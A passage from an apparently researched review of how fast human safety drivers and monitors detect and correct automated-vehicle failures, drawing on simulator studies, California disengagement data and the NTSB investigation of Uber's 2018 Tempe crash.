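| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

The same people, with a finger beside the same control, took from about one second to nearly six to respond. A slow drift probably looks like ordinary wandering at first, and the fault becomes clear only gradually. Some participants may also have noticed the drift but waited, since they only had to keep the car on the road.

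In half of the trials, participants also listened for certain letters in a stream of speech, pressed a button with their thumb when they heard one and kept count. This mental load delayed their takeovers by 0.1 to 0.2 s. It also made the timing about 10% more variable and the first steering correction about 12% smaller. The effects were small, but the task left participants' eyes on the road and their fingers free, unlike typing notes on a tablet.

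The car left the road in only nine trials (0.25%). In all nine, the participant had taken over, but too late to complete the correction.

Real supervisors would probably do worse. Every trial contained a steering error, even if some were negligible, so participants were waiting for one. There was no traffic and little else to look at. In studies with takeover requests, drivers who did not expect the request responded about 1 s later than those who had experienced one. Mole and colleagues used their statistical model to estimate the effect of an extra second's delay when a car stops turning partway round a typical British bend, on a rural road at 60 mph or a motorway at 70 mph. The car would leave its lane in more than three-quarters of cases.

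In the motorway case, the car would cross the lane edge after 2.7 s, and by the formula an expectant supervisor would take over with about 1.3 s left. An extra second of delay would leave 0.3 s, less than the half second the researchers thought a driver needs to steer back. This extrapolates from young volunteers in a simulator at 18 mph, so the percentage shouldn't be taken literally. Still, the margin is so small that even half a second of surprise would use up much of it.

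*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) also found that steering faults leave a driver little time to react. It simulated attacks on a driver-assistance system and varied the reaction time of a simulated driver. With steering faults, the driver prevented 77.5% of accidents when reacting after 1.0 s, 56% after 1.5 s and 40% after 3.5 s. When the fault was in the measured distance to the vehicle ahead, the share prevented fell only from 53% to 42% over the same range.

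### California's test drivers

The people in these experiments were not professional safety drivers. The main data on professionals come from California, which for a few years required companies to report how long their test drivers needed to take over. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first batch of reports, covering September 2014 to November 2015. Google's drivers averaged 0.83 s over 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's 0.84 s over 487.

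These figures cover only part of the response. California defined reaction time as the period between an alert about a technology failure and the driver's assumption of manual control, so the figures leave out the time a driver would need to notice a failure without an alert. The companies also timed their own staff, and several reported only an upper limit, such as "less than 1 second", which Dixit and colleagues could not use. Slow responses can also be lost in the averages. The standard deviation for Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 s, larger than the mean, and since no reaction time can be below zero, some drivers must have taken much longer than average.

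The most relevant cases are those in which drivers took over without an alert. Google reported 69 of them and concluded from simulations that 13 would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over, so its drivers did catch some dangerous errors unaided. But California's definition provides no starting point for timing these interventions, and the cases don't include errors that drivers missed. In February 2016, for example, a test driver did not take over when a Google car in automated mode wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way, and the car caused a minor collision.

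Later analyses mostly extended the same data. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) puts the averages from three studies at 0.83 to 0.87 s. A 2019 follow-up by Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi covered reports from 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, these included 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s. This wide range suggests that the companies used different measurement methods, and perhaps different alerts.

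Dinges and Durisek (2019), in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*, note that only early versions of the annual report required reaction times, and their data stop in 2017. Newer timings of professional safety drivers are hard to find, and Liang and colleagues still relied on the California figures for drivers in real cars in their 2026 review. Today's safety drivers supervise much better software, so those figures may not apply to them.

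### Does training make a supervisor faster?

The professional test drivers in California responded to an alert in less than half the 2.72 s average from the takeover literature. The gap may reflect attention more than training, because many participants in those experiments were reading, watching videos or talking on the phone when the request came, while the test drivers were supposed to be watching the road. Ordinary drivers who are paying attention make a fairer comparison. Dixit and colleagues cite a study in which such drivers took 0.82 s to brake in a test vehicle, almost exactly the time the professionals took to respond to an alert. Training seems to add little speed once a person knows they have to act.

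It could help more with recognising the failure. Google's test drivers went through formal training, and the companies told drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary. A supervisor with that instruction can take control without being sure that the car is about to make a mistake. The California data cannot show how much this helps.

Experience may slow supervisors' reactions and so counteract their training. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose as a company's cars accumulated miles, which they attributed to growing trust. But the correlations were weak (0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz), with mileage accounting for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. Favarò and colleagues seem to have found no reliable effect in the longer series.

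Choosing supervisors with quick reactions has limits too, because someone who is fast on average will still sometimes be slow. In the steering experiment, about 61% of the variability in takeover timing came from variation within each person's own responses, and about 35% came from differences between people.

Ordinary drivers also judge their own takeovers poorly, which is a reason not to rely on supervisors' accounts of theirs. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues put 40 people in a simulator and alerted them at the moment the automation switched off on a curve. The car left its lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one participant described the takeover as successful. Of the 78% who first steered and accelerated, about a third remembered braking. Trained staff may judge themselves more accurately, but a company would need vehicle recordings to check.

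On this evidence, trained staff probably respond more slowly to subtler failures, as ordinary drivers do, but ordinary drivers' exact response times probably don't apply to them.

### How much time could a held button save?

A monitor whose finger rests on a stop button saves most of the time needed to move to a control. The button may also simplify the choice of action, since the monitor only has to decide whether to press it. But it does not help the monitor see the hazard or recognise that the automation will not handle it, and the steering experiment suggests that these steps take up most of the time. Participants in that experiment had a control within a finger's reach and still took nearly six seconds to respond to the mildest of the four recurring failures.

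None of these studies timed a supervisor pressing a held stop button, using a door control or braking with a passenger-seat pedal, so the stop-only role's supposed speed advantage remains an assumption. They also did not time driving instructors, who would be an obvious group to study because they watch a fallible driver from the passenger seat and the driver gives no warning.

Reaction times in other vehicles give a rough estimate of how much time a monitor might save with a hand-operated stop control. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* quotes average brake reaction times of 1.13 s for car drivers and 0.60 s for motorcyclists. A motorcyclist's front brake is a lever under the fingers, while a car driver usually has to move a foot from one pedal to another, so part of the half-second difference may come from the shorter movement. The riders and drivers may also have differed in other ways,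 such as how much they expected the signal. Saving half a second would be enough at 40 mph, where a monitor has to act 0.3 s sooner to match a swerve around a stationary object, but not at 65 mph, where the monitor has to act 1.1 s sooner.

A stop button might save time after the press as well, if it triggers full braking at once. In the takeovers Wang and Zhou examined, where a car was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead, drivers' peak braking had a median of only 3.3 m/s². Many of them may not have needed to brake harder, but a driver who does need full braking can lose time by pressing the pedal gradually. Any delay between the button and the brakes would offset this gain, so a useful experiment would measure the time from the start of an unannounced failure to the moment the car slows.

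## Do hands on the wheel make a successful intervention more likely?

Having hands on the steering wheel should save a safety driver time, just as having a finger on a stop button saves a monitor time. Nobody seems to have measured this for the button, so the nearest evidence comes from several teams' experiments with the wheel, and their results conflict. On a test track, drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as drivers who did not. In two other experiments, drivers with a hand on the wheel responded more often or much sooner.

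### Crashing with both hands ready

The test-track evidence comes from Volvo. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses the recordings of 76 of these drivers to time their movements. Because both papers describe the same crashes, the second does not independently confirm the first.

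Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg and followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). A driver in the back seat controlled the car to simulate very reliable automation. The researchers had told participants to supervise the car continuously, that the automation could not handle some hazards, such as objects in the lane, and that they could steer or brake at any time. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a warning on the dashboard. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than 5 s and a sound after 10 s. The other 46 could put their hands where they liked.

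After half an hour, the participant's car came over a crest and a stationary object, either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car, appeared about 11 s ahead. The lead car hid the object again when it was about 8 s away, then suddenly left the lane and exposed it at about 3 s, or 60 m. The participant's car did not brake or give any warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object. The crash rate was 30% (9 of 30) among those who had to hold the wheel and 26% (12 of 46) among the others. Pipkorn and colleagues compared timing only among the 60 drivers who had received the same classroom training, half of whom had to hold the wheel. The median driver began to steer 1.31 s before reaching the object in the hands-on group and 1.58 s before reaching it in the other group. The drivers who did not have to hold the wheel therefore steered slightly earlier, but the difference could easily be due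 to chance (p = 0.53).

The rule kept hands on the wheel, with 28 of the 30 drivers holding it 13.5 s before the object, but this didn't save them any time they needed. The median driver showed a first sign of surprise, such as a stretched neck, about 7.5 s before the object and then took about six seconds to start steering. Drivers with their hands in their laps had ample time to move them to the wheel while deciding what to do. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered and none braked. All but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 s, so inattention in the final moments doesn't explain this.

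The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from holding the wheel. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in crash rates runs from 17 percentage points fewer crashes with the hands-on-wheel rule to 25 points more. At the favourable end of that interval, the rule would prevent about two-thirds of the crashes. The experiment also compared drivers with and without the rule, and some of those without it may have held the wheel anyway.

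### Trust and mistaken expectation

The drivers who crashed differed from the rest mainly in what they had expected the car to do. After the event, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they had trusted the automation to handle the object. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust; another 26 had low trust and four fell in between. The median high-trust driver started steering 1.10 s before reaching the object, compared with 1.91 s for low-trust drivers.

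Holding the wheel made no visible difference to the drivers most at risk, those with high trust. Of these, 9 of 20 crashed with the hands-on rule (45%) and 12 of 26 crashed without it (46%). There is also no sign that the rule made drivers more sceptical, since two-thirds of those who had to hold the wheel reported high trust, compared with 57% of the others.

Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers supervising automation must understand that they need to act, and that looking at the hazard with their hands on the wheel is not enough. Pipkorn and colleagues summarise interviews and questionnaires from the same sessions, in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. More than three-quarters said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they had to act themselves.

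Drivers rated their trust after the event, so the ratings should be treated with some caution. Someone who has just hit a rubbish bag may report high trust because it explains the crash. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore do not claim that trust caused the crashes, only that the two were associated. Another analysis of the same drivers used visual attention measured before the event, which hindsight cannot have affected. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, although this gives little information about trust.

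Pipkorn and colleagues explain the late responses by extending the model of failed cruise control described earlier, in which drivers disregard a closing gap because they expect the automation to correct it. An object appears to grow as the car approaches it. A driver who expects the car to avoid the object also expects this growth to stop, and so tolerates more growth before acting. This fits the high-trust group's late steering, but more than half of that group still avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers were still tracking the approach moment to moment, whereas the drivers who crashed were watching the situation only in general terms. The evidence for this is thin, because although high-trust drivers who avoided the object showed surprise earlier than those who hit it, the difference (p = 0.028) did not meet the paper's threshold of 0.01.

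### Experiments in which a hand on the wheel helped

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, found a large benefit from keeping a hand on the wheel, at least for the first hazard. They divided 91 students into seven groups, most of them to test automation that takes over from a distracted driver. Only two groups, of 13 students each, supervised continuous automation, one required to keep a hand on the wheel and the other to keep both hands off.

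The equipment was a desktop simulator with a computer monitor and a gaming wheel and pedals. Throughout the drive, which lasted less than three minutes, participants also did a memory task on a laptop to one side, using a mouse to enter the last number they had seen. The simulated car travelled at 70 km/h and drove straight at two obstacles without warning. The counts of participants who made no response were:

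| Group | Fallen tree, about 5 s to respond | Stalled motorcycle, about 2 s to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off | 10 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Hand on wheel | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |

The groups were tiny, but if hand position made no difference, a gap as large as the one at the fallen tree would arise by chance in only about 1 in 200 such experiments. Another 12 students drove the car themselves while doing the same memory task, and none of them hit either obstacle.

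These counts do not show how many collisions the participants avoided, because the researchers counted any steering or braking between the obstacle's appearance and contact with it. Some of the responses may have been accidental, since a hand resting on a wheel can turn it slightly. Cabrall and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have been unsure which responses the simulation allowed. Being told to hold the wheel suggests that steering is allowed, and 11 of the 13 students in that group steered in response to the tree, while none of them braked.

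Holding the wheel did not make the students watch the road more. The eye-tracking system classified them as distracted for 74% of the drive with a hand on the wheel and 76% with hands off. The time needed to reach the wheel also cannot explain why ten people did nothing for five seconds. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that contact with the wheel reminds people that driving is still their job. Responses to the second obstacle fit this idea. Everyone had learned from the tree that the automation could miss an obstacle, and the hands-off group now responded as often as the other group, even though they had less than half as much time.

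*Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?* by Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) reports an even larger difference in response time in an experiment on steering failure. A Level 2 system stopped working without an alert, and the car began to drift out of its lane. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 s on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5 s. Every hands-on driver acted before the car crossed the lane boundary.

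The 4.8 s gap is roughly ten times as long as it takes to put one's hands back on a wheel, so the hands-on drivers must have recognised the failure sooner or been readier to act on it. One plausible reason is that a driver holding the wheel can feel the automation turning it, and may notice when the turning stops before the car looks out of place. Volvo's participants had no such cue because their car's steering was working normally and the danger was in the road ahead.

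Pipkorn and colleagues accept that hands on the wheel may help with steering faults. They cite an earlier experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), in which the car also drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers who ignored reminders to watch the road then had to hold the wheel. Interventions were more successful with this arrangement, although the reminders may have contributed. Pipkorn and colleagues also note that a driver holding the wheel may counter-steer by reflex when the car swerves.

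In an interview reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a user of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta said that if the system jerks the wheel while your hands are on it, you automatically disengage it. This reflex skips the decision to intervene, which saves time if the automation is making a mistake but counteracts the swerve if it is correct.

### How long it takes to get the hands back

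*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) measured the movement itself, to give crash investigators figures for judging whether a driver could have avoided a collision. The 32 participants, aged 24 to 46, sat in a shortened VW Golf on a moving platform and supervised a Level 2 system on a simulated country road. The system drove without error for almost 9 km. It then took a bend too fast for its lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s², and the car ran wide into the opposite lane, where an oncoming vehicle was 2.75 s from a collision. A warning did not appear until about 0.35 s after the car had crossed the centre line.

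One participant had been steering throughout and so was not relying on the system. The other 31 all crossed the centre line, and 29 of them had their hands on or between their knees as they did so. Paula and colleagues report a steering reaction time of 1.18 to 1.74 s, which they obtained by adding up three intervals:

| Interval | Start and end | Average | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
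| Information processing | Car reaches the centre line; hands begin to move | 0.37 s | 0.25–0.49 s |
| Hands-on time | Hands begin to move; wheel has turned 5 degrees | 0.44 s | 0.34–0.54 s |
| Steering actuation | Steering begins; wheel reaches its largest angle | 0.65 s | 0.59–0.71 s |

The three lower limits add up to 1.18 s and the three upper limits to 1.74 s, so the range expresses uncertainty about the average driver. Individuals varied more widely. The measured time ends when the driver has turned the wheel as far as they are going to, while many other studies measure only until steering begins. By that more common measure, the average was about 0.8 s.

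The timing also started late. Paula and colleagues began measuring when the car reached the centre line, because participants said they had recognised the need to act at about that point, so the measurement excludes the moments before, when the car was already running wide. This helps to explain why information processing took only 0.37 s on average, whereas drivers in the silent steering experiment by Mole and colleagues took several seconds to respond to mild failures.

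The average hands-on time of 0.44 s is roughly the most that these drivers could have saved by holding the wheel. The real saving would be smaller because a driver already holding the wheel still needs time to turn it 5 degrees. The experiment had no hands-on group, so it could not measure the real saving. On average, the cars spent 1.91 s in the opposite lane, which left about 0.8 s before the oncoming vehicle would have reached them. With hands on the wheel, the margin might have been nearer 1.3 s. That is a useful gain in safety, but on these timings the car would still have entered the opposite lane.

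fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a report by an engineering firm for the German car industry association, gives about 0.3 s for the same movement, based on earlier experiments. Paula and colleagues suggest that in one of these, drivers may have held their hands just below the wheel. If so, the two figures roughly show the difference between hands near the wheel and hands on the knees, and hands kept near it would lose little compared with hands on it.

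Posture can add to the delay. Muto, Oikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Behavior during Takeover Request of Autonomous Vehicle*, had 20 young men sit in six different positions, all with their hands off the wheel, in a car simulator at 100 km/h. A box fell from a lorry and an alarm told them to take over, 5.5 s before the car would reach it. These are three of the six positions:

| Posture | Time to grasp the wheel | Time to put a foot on the brake |
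|---|---|---|
| Facing forwards, feet on the floor | 0.94 s | 0.80 s |
| Facing the passenger seat, feet on the floor | 1.20 s | 1.03 s |
| Facing the passenger seat, legs crossed on the seat | 1.51 s | 1.69 s |

Safety drivers should not sit cross-legged, but many probably turn to talk to a colleague, and turning delayed participants' responses by about a quarter of a second. Foot position mattered more for braking. Participants who faced forwards with the right foot tucked under the left leg took 1.22 s to reach the brake, 50% longer than with both feet on the floor. Because an alarm signalled when to act, the differences between postures mostly reflect the time needed to move, and even the worst posture added less than a second.

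When drivers have very little time to intervene, fractions of a second can decide the outcome. In *Vehicle Automation Emergency Scenario*, Loeb, Vo-Phamhi and colleagues (2021) put 60 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car that prompted them to intervene on a bend, 2.2 s before a collision. Only 12% had their hands on the wheel. Everyone who reacted within 0.65 s avoided the crash, and everyone who took longer than 0.9 s crashed. The 0.25 s between these limits is less than Paula's participants needed to bring their hands to the wheel and start turning it.

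Without a warning, moving the hands to the wheel uses up time that may already be short. In the silent steering experiment, participants had their hands on the wheel and had 1.1 s left when they took over from the most severe recurring failure. Starting with their hands on their knees would have used 0.44 s of that, leaving about 0.7 s, only slightly more than the half second needed to steer back. The same delay would hardly have mattered with the mildest recurring failure.

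### Waiting with the control in reach

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, separated seeing a hazard from acting on it. Forty-eight drivers in a Leeds simulator travelled an urban road at 30 mph, sometimes driving manually and sometimes supervising with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. In each drive, one pedestrian stepped out from the left, another from the right, and an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. Other, similar pedestrians and cars stopped in time and posed no danger.

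Eye-tracking showed that people looked at the three real hazards about equally early whether they were driving or supervising. But when supervising, they began to brake or steer later, by an average of 0.97 s for the pedestrian from the left, 0.64 s for the one from the right and 1.05 s for the turning car. They also reacted less often to the pedestrians who stopped at the roadside. People tended to act before a hazard had fully developed when they were driving, but to wait until it had when they were supervising.

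Returning the hands to the wheel would explain perhaps 0.3 to 0.4 s of the delay, and moving a foot back to the brake may explain some more. Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may also have expected the system to respond, as in the Volvo experiments, even though the researchers had told them that it could not detect any hazards. The instructions may also have added to the delay, because participants had to keep the automation engaged as much as possible and so had good reason not to intervene until they were sure. No group supervised with hands on the wheel, so it is impossible to say how much of the delay came from hand position.

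The second scenario by Paula and colleagues is a clearer example of people hesitating with a control in reach. The car's emergency braking came on by mistake while a lorry was following behind. The driver could override it only by pressing the accelerator. Of the 32 participants:

- 7 pressed the accelerator before the car had stopped;
- 7 pressed the brake;
- 9 put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it;
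- 9 did not move their foot at all.

Half of the participants had experience with driver assistance and had read a sheet explaining how to override the braking, but they did not differ significantly from the rest. The seven who pressed the accelerator took 0.82 s on average to start moving their foot and another 1.09 s to press the pedal, and five of them hesitated on the way. Nine others rested a foot on the accelerator, so they had found the correct control but lacked the confidence that pressing it was right. Accelerating when the car brakes in an apparent emergency goes against habit, so this decision is harder than most a supervisor faces. A supervisor with only a stop button could not have overridden the braking at all.

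### Movement, recognition and the kind of hazard

These findings can be reconciled if having hands on the wheel shortens the driver's movement but doesn't help the driver recognise the need to act. In the Volvo experiments, the object was visible long enough for everyone to reach the wheel, so saving a few tenths of a second could not help drivers who were waiting for the car to act. In Loeb's emergency, an alarm alerted drivers, and a fraction of a second separated success from failure.

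The idea that hands on the wheel only save movement time doesn't fit the other experiments as well. If that were their only benefit, they should have mattered more at Cabrall's second obstacle, which allowed 2 s, than at the first, which allowed 5 s, but they mattered more at the first. In Hussain's experiment, the hands-on drivers' advantage was far too large to come from saved movement time alone.

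The type of hazard explains part of the conflict. When the steering itself fails, holding the wheel helps with recognition because the driver may feel the fault. When the car steers normally towards an object, the wheel gives no sign of danger. Cabrall's fallen tree is an exception, since a hand on the wheel helped there although nothing was wrong with the steering.

Distraction may account for the exception. Volvo's participants had no second task and got repeated dashboard warnings to watch the road. Cabrall's participants were distracted for about three-quarters of the drive and got no such warnings, so the hand on the wheel may have been their only reminder of their role. If so, a hands-on rule would help a distracted supervisor more than one whose gaze the company already monitors. This is a guess, because neither experiment varied both distraction and hand position.

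fka reached a similar conclusion from field tests, a user survey and four simulator studies in Germany and the United States. With a camera to monitor the driver's gaze, hands-free supervision did not lengthen intervention times at the system's limits. But the comparison was between systems that monitor gaze and systems that monitor hands, so it cannot show what hand position does by itself. The report's client also represents companies with an interest in selling hands-free systems. And where its literature review covers emergencies without a warning, it relies on the Volvo sessions for the finding that hand position made little difference, so that part adds no independent evidence.

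Holding the wheel therefore probably saves a safety driver who is watching the road 0.3 to 0.4 s when there is an object ahead, and possibly much more when there is a steering fault. The first saving affects the comparison with a stop button because, at 40 mph, a monitor needs a 0.3 s head start to match a swerve. A safety driver with hands on their knees gives the monitor roughly that head start, but one already holding the wheel does not. In a steering fault, a monitor with a finger on the stop button saves a similar amount of movement time but has to see the drift, because the button, unlike the wheel, does not move when the steering goes wrong.

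## Why do supervisors with full control still fail to act?

The safety driver in Uber's test car had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of the road when the car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 s before the impact and braked after it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, could examine the failure closely because the car recorded what its software detected and where the driver was looking.

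### The Tempe crash, second by second

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. At 9:58 p.m., with the street lights on, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

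| Time before impact | Speed | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 44 mph | | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Classifies her as a bicycle; still predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around | Looking down |
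| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; holds back braking for 1 s | Looks up about 0.2 s later |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Switches off because the driver steers | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 s after | 37 mph | | Brakes |

The driver had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 s continuously. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged events for Uber, but its records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

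Uber required its drivers to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. A driver could immediately switch off the automated driving system by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. The driver therefore had every control she needed, and the rule should have kept her hands and feet close to them.

### Why the software did not brake

The software detected Herzberg early but didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so after each change it treated Herzberg as a new object with no known direction of travel.

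Once the software predicted a collision, Uber's rules for emergency braking prevented it from responding. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to act. It did not alert the driver that this second had begun. If the car still could not avoid the collision within those limits, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

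Braking could build up no faster than 5 m/s³, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², and the impact was only 1.2 s away. By a rough calculation, braking within these limits without the one-second wait would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's installation disabled it whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming the sensors worked ideally. In 17 of them, the factory system avoided the collision by slowing the car enough for her to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10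 mph.

### How late could the driver have acted?

The car came out of a bend 3.9 s before the impact, with Herzberg about 74 m ahead. NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 s of leaving the bend would have stopped the car in time. This estimate is cautious because NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 s the car needs to stop from the time to impact, and a car covers much less ground in 2.1 s of braking than at constant speed. With the 0.92 g of braking that police measured at the site, the car stops from 44 mph in 21 m, a distance it covers in 1.1 s without braking. An attentive driver could therefore still have stopped in time by braking fully about 1.1 s before the impact, 2.8 s after the bend.

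The driver looked up about 1 s before the impact, just after that last chance. Braking at once might still have reduced the impact speed, but she needed most of that second to see the danger and start turning the wheel.

This supervisor failed at the first of the four links, noticing the hazard. A stop button that applied the brakes fully would have prevented the collision if someone had pressed it in time, so full manual control gave the driver no advantage here.

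The NTSB concluded that the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system probably caused the crash, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against overreliance on automation. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the decision of the pedestrian, Herzberg, to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

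### Fading attention and misplaced trust

People are poor at watching for rare events even when they try hard. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, showed this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after the Royal Air Force had asked why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key when it made a rare jump of twice the usual distance. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half hour of a two-hour session, and more than a quarter after that.

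In a simulator experiment by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), drivers supervised an automated car for 40 minutes, watching for hazards. They detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on, and they found the work demanding and stressful.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying design problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask people to watch for the automation's mistakes, which people do particularly badly. The person must also take over in the hardest situations, with skills that have faded through lack of practice.

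Overreliance is a separate problem from fading attention. It develops because the automation usually works, and it can affect even a fresh supervisor. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do two tasks by hand while automation watched a set of engine gauges for them. The volunteers caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They caught nearly all the failures when watching the gauges was their only task, so they could detect them but had turned their attention to the other tasks.

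NTSB called the Tempe driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The timing supports this explanation better than fading attention, since her phone was streaming before the car reached the public road. She had completed the same loop 73 times in automated mode, covering about 820 miles. If the software made one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, more than nine in ten drivers would cover that distance without encountering one. But some people would watch television at work however well the software performed, and a single crash is not enough to distinguish overreliance from ordinary misconduct.

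Other drivers at Uber had also used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Uber mostly checked recordings after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number may have been much higher.

### A second person in the car

Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, and the other in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's planned path and noting unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the second person with the tablet, which let it put more cars on the road with the same staff. The Tempe driver began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

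A colleague in the vehicle can notice a hazard that the driver misses, and their presence can also discourage the driver from watching television. Discouraging distraction may matter more, because the Tempe driver looked away for long periods throughout the trip, and a person sitting next to her would have had half an hour to object.

The first effect is easy to overestimate. If two supervisors each miss 20% of hazards and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. But if half of each person's misses have a shared cause, such as glare or the same trust in the software, together they miss about 11%. Uber's original arrangement would have done worse than that whenever the second person was looking at the laptop.

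A colleague without a brake also has to warn the driver, which takes time. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues describe one such warning in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* Twelve people each drove a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot system on English public roads for about 40 minutes. A safety driver in the passenger seat had an emergency stop button on the central display and was told to prompt anyone who ignored the car's warnings. Eleven of the drivers received at least one visual reminder to hold the wheel, which appeared after 60 s with their hands off it. One of them, who was looking at the road and seemed at ease, missed the visual reminder and was confused by the sound that followed 15 s later. The safety driver told this person to hold the wheel, and they did so 2 s after the sound started.

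The prompt worked, but this was a single case and not an emergency. If a warned driver at Tempe had needed 2 s to start braking, the colleague would have had to speak at least 3.1 s before the impact, which was no more than 0.8 s after the car left the bend. A colleague with their own brake could have waited 2 s longer. This is a good reason to give the second person a stop control while the driver keeps the wheel and pedals, though none of this evidence measures how well such a pair performs.

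When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. The person in the passenger seat took over the tablet and served as a second observer. The NTSB concluded that this arrangement, together with live monitoring of the driver's attention, "begins to address" the earlier failures of oversight, but the NTSB did not measure whether the drivers became more attentive.

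### Cameras that watch the driver

Uber's car had a camera pointed at the driver, and it recorded every glance at the phone. Uber's supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this driver's. The company had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Supervisors who review recordings by hand can check only a small part of a fleet's driving. Uber's Tempe centre had 254 drivers and 16 supervisors, or about 16 drivers per supervisor. If every driver spent 30 hours a week on the road and every supervisor watched 10 hours of recordings a week, the supervisors would see about 2% of the driving. These reviews may deter drivers who know about them from looking away, but they won't interrupt a driver who is doing so.

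After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver has looked away for several seconds, and at the same time sends a report to a supervisor. How useful the chime is in an emergency depends on the delay. The Tempe driver's last glance began 6 s before the impact, and the last chance to stop came 4.9 s later:

| Chime sounds after | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|
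| 2 s | 2.9 s |
| 3 s | 1.9 s |
| 4 s | 0.9 s |

A driver who needs 1.5 s to look up, understand the scene and brake would have stopped in time if the alarm had a delay of 2 or 3 s, but not 4 s. But even a slow alarm might have prevented this crash by sounding earlier in the trip. Seven of the driver's glances in the last three minutes lasted at least 3 s, and a supervisor receiving repeated reports could have called the car back.

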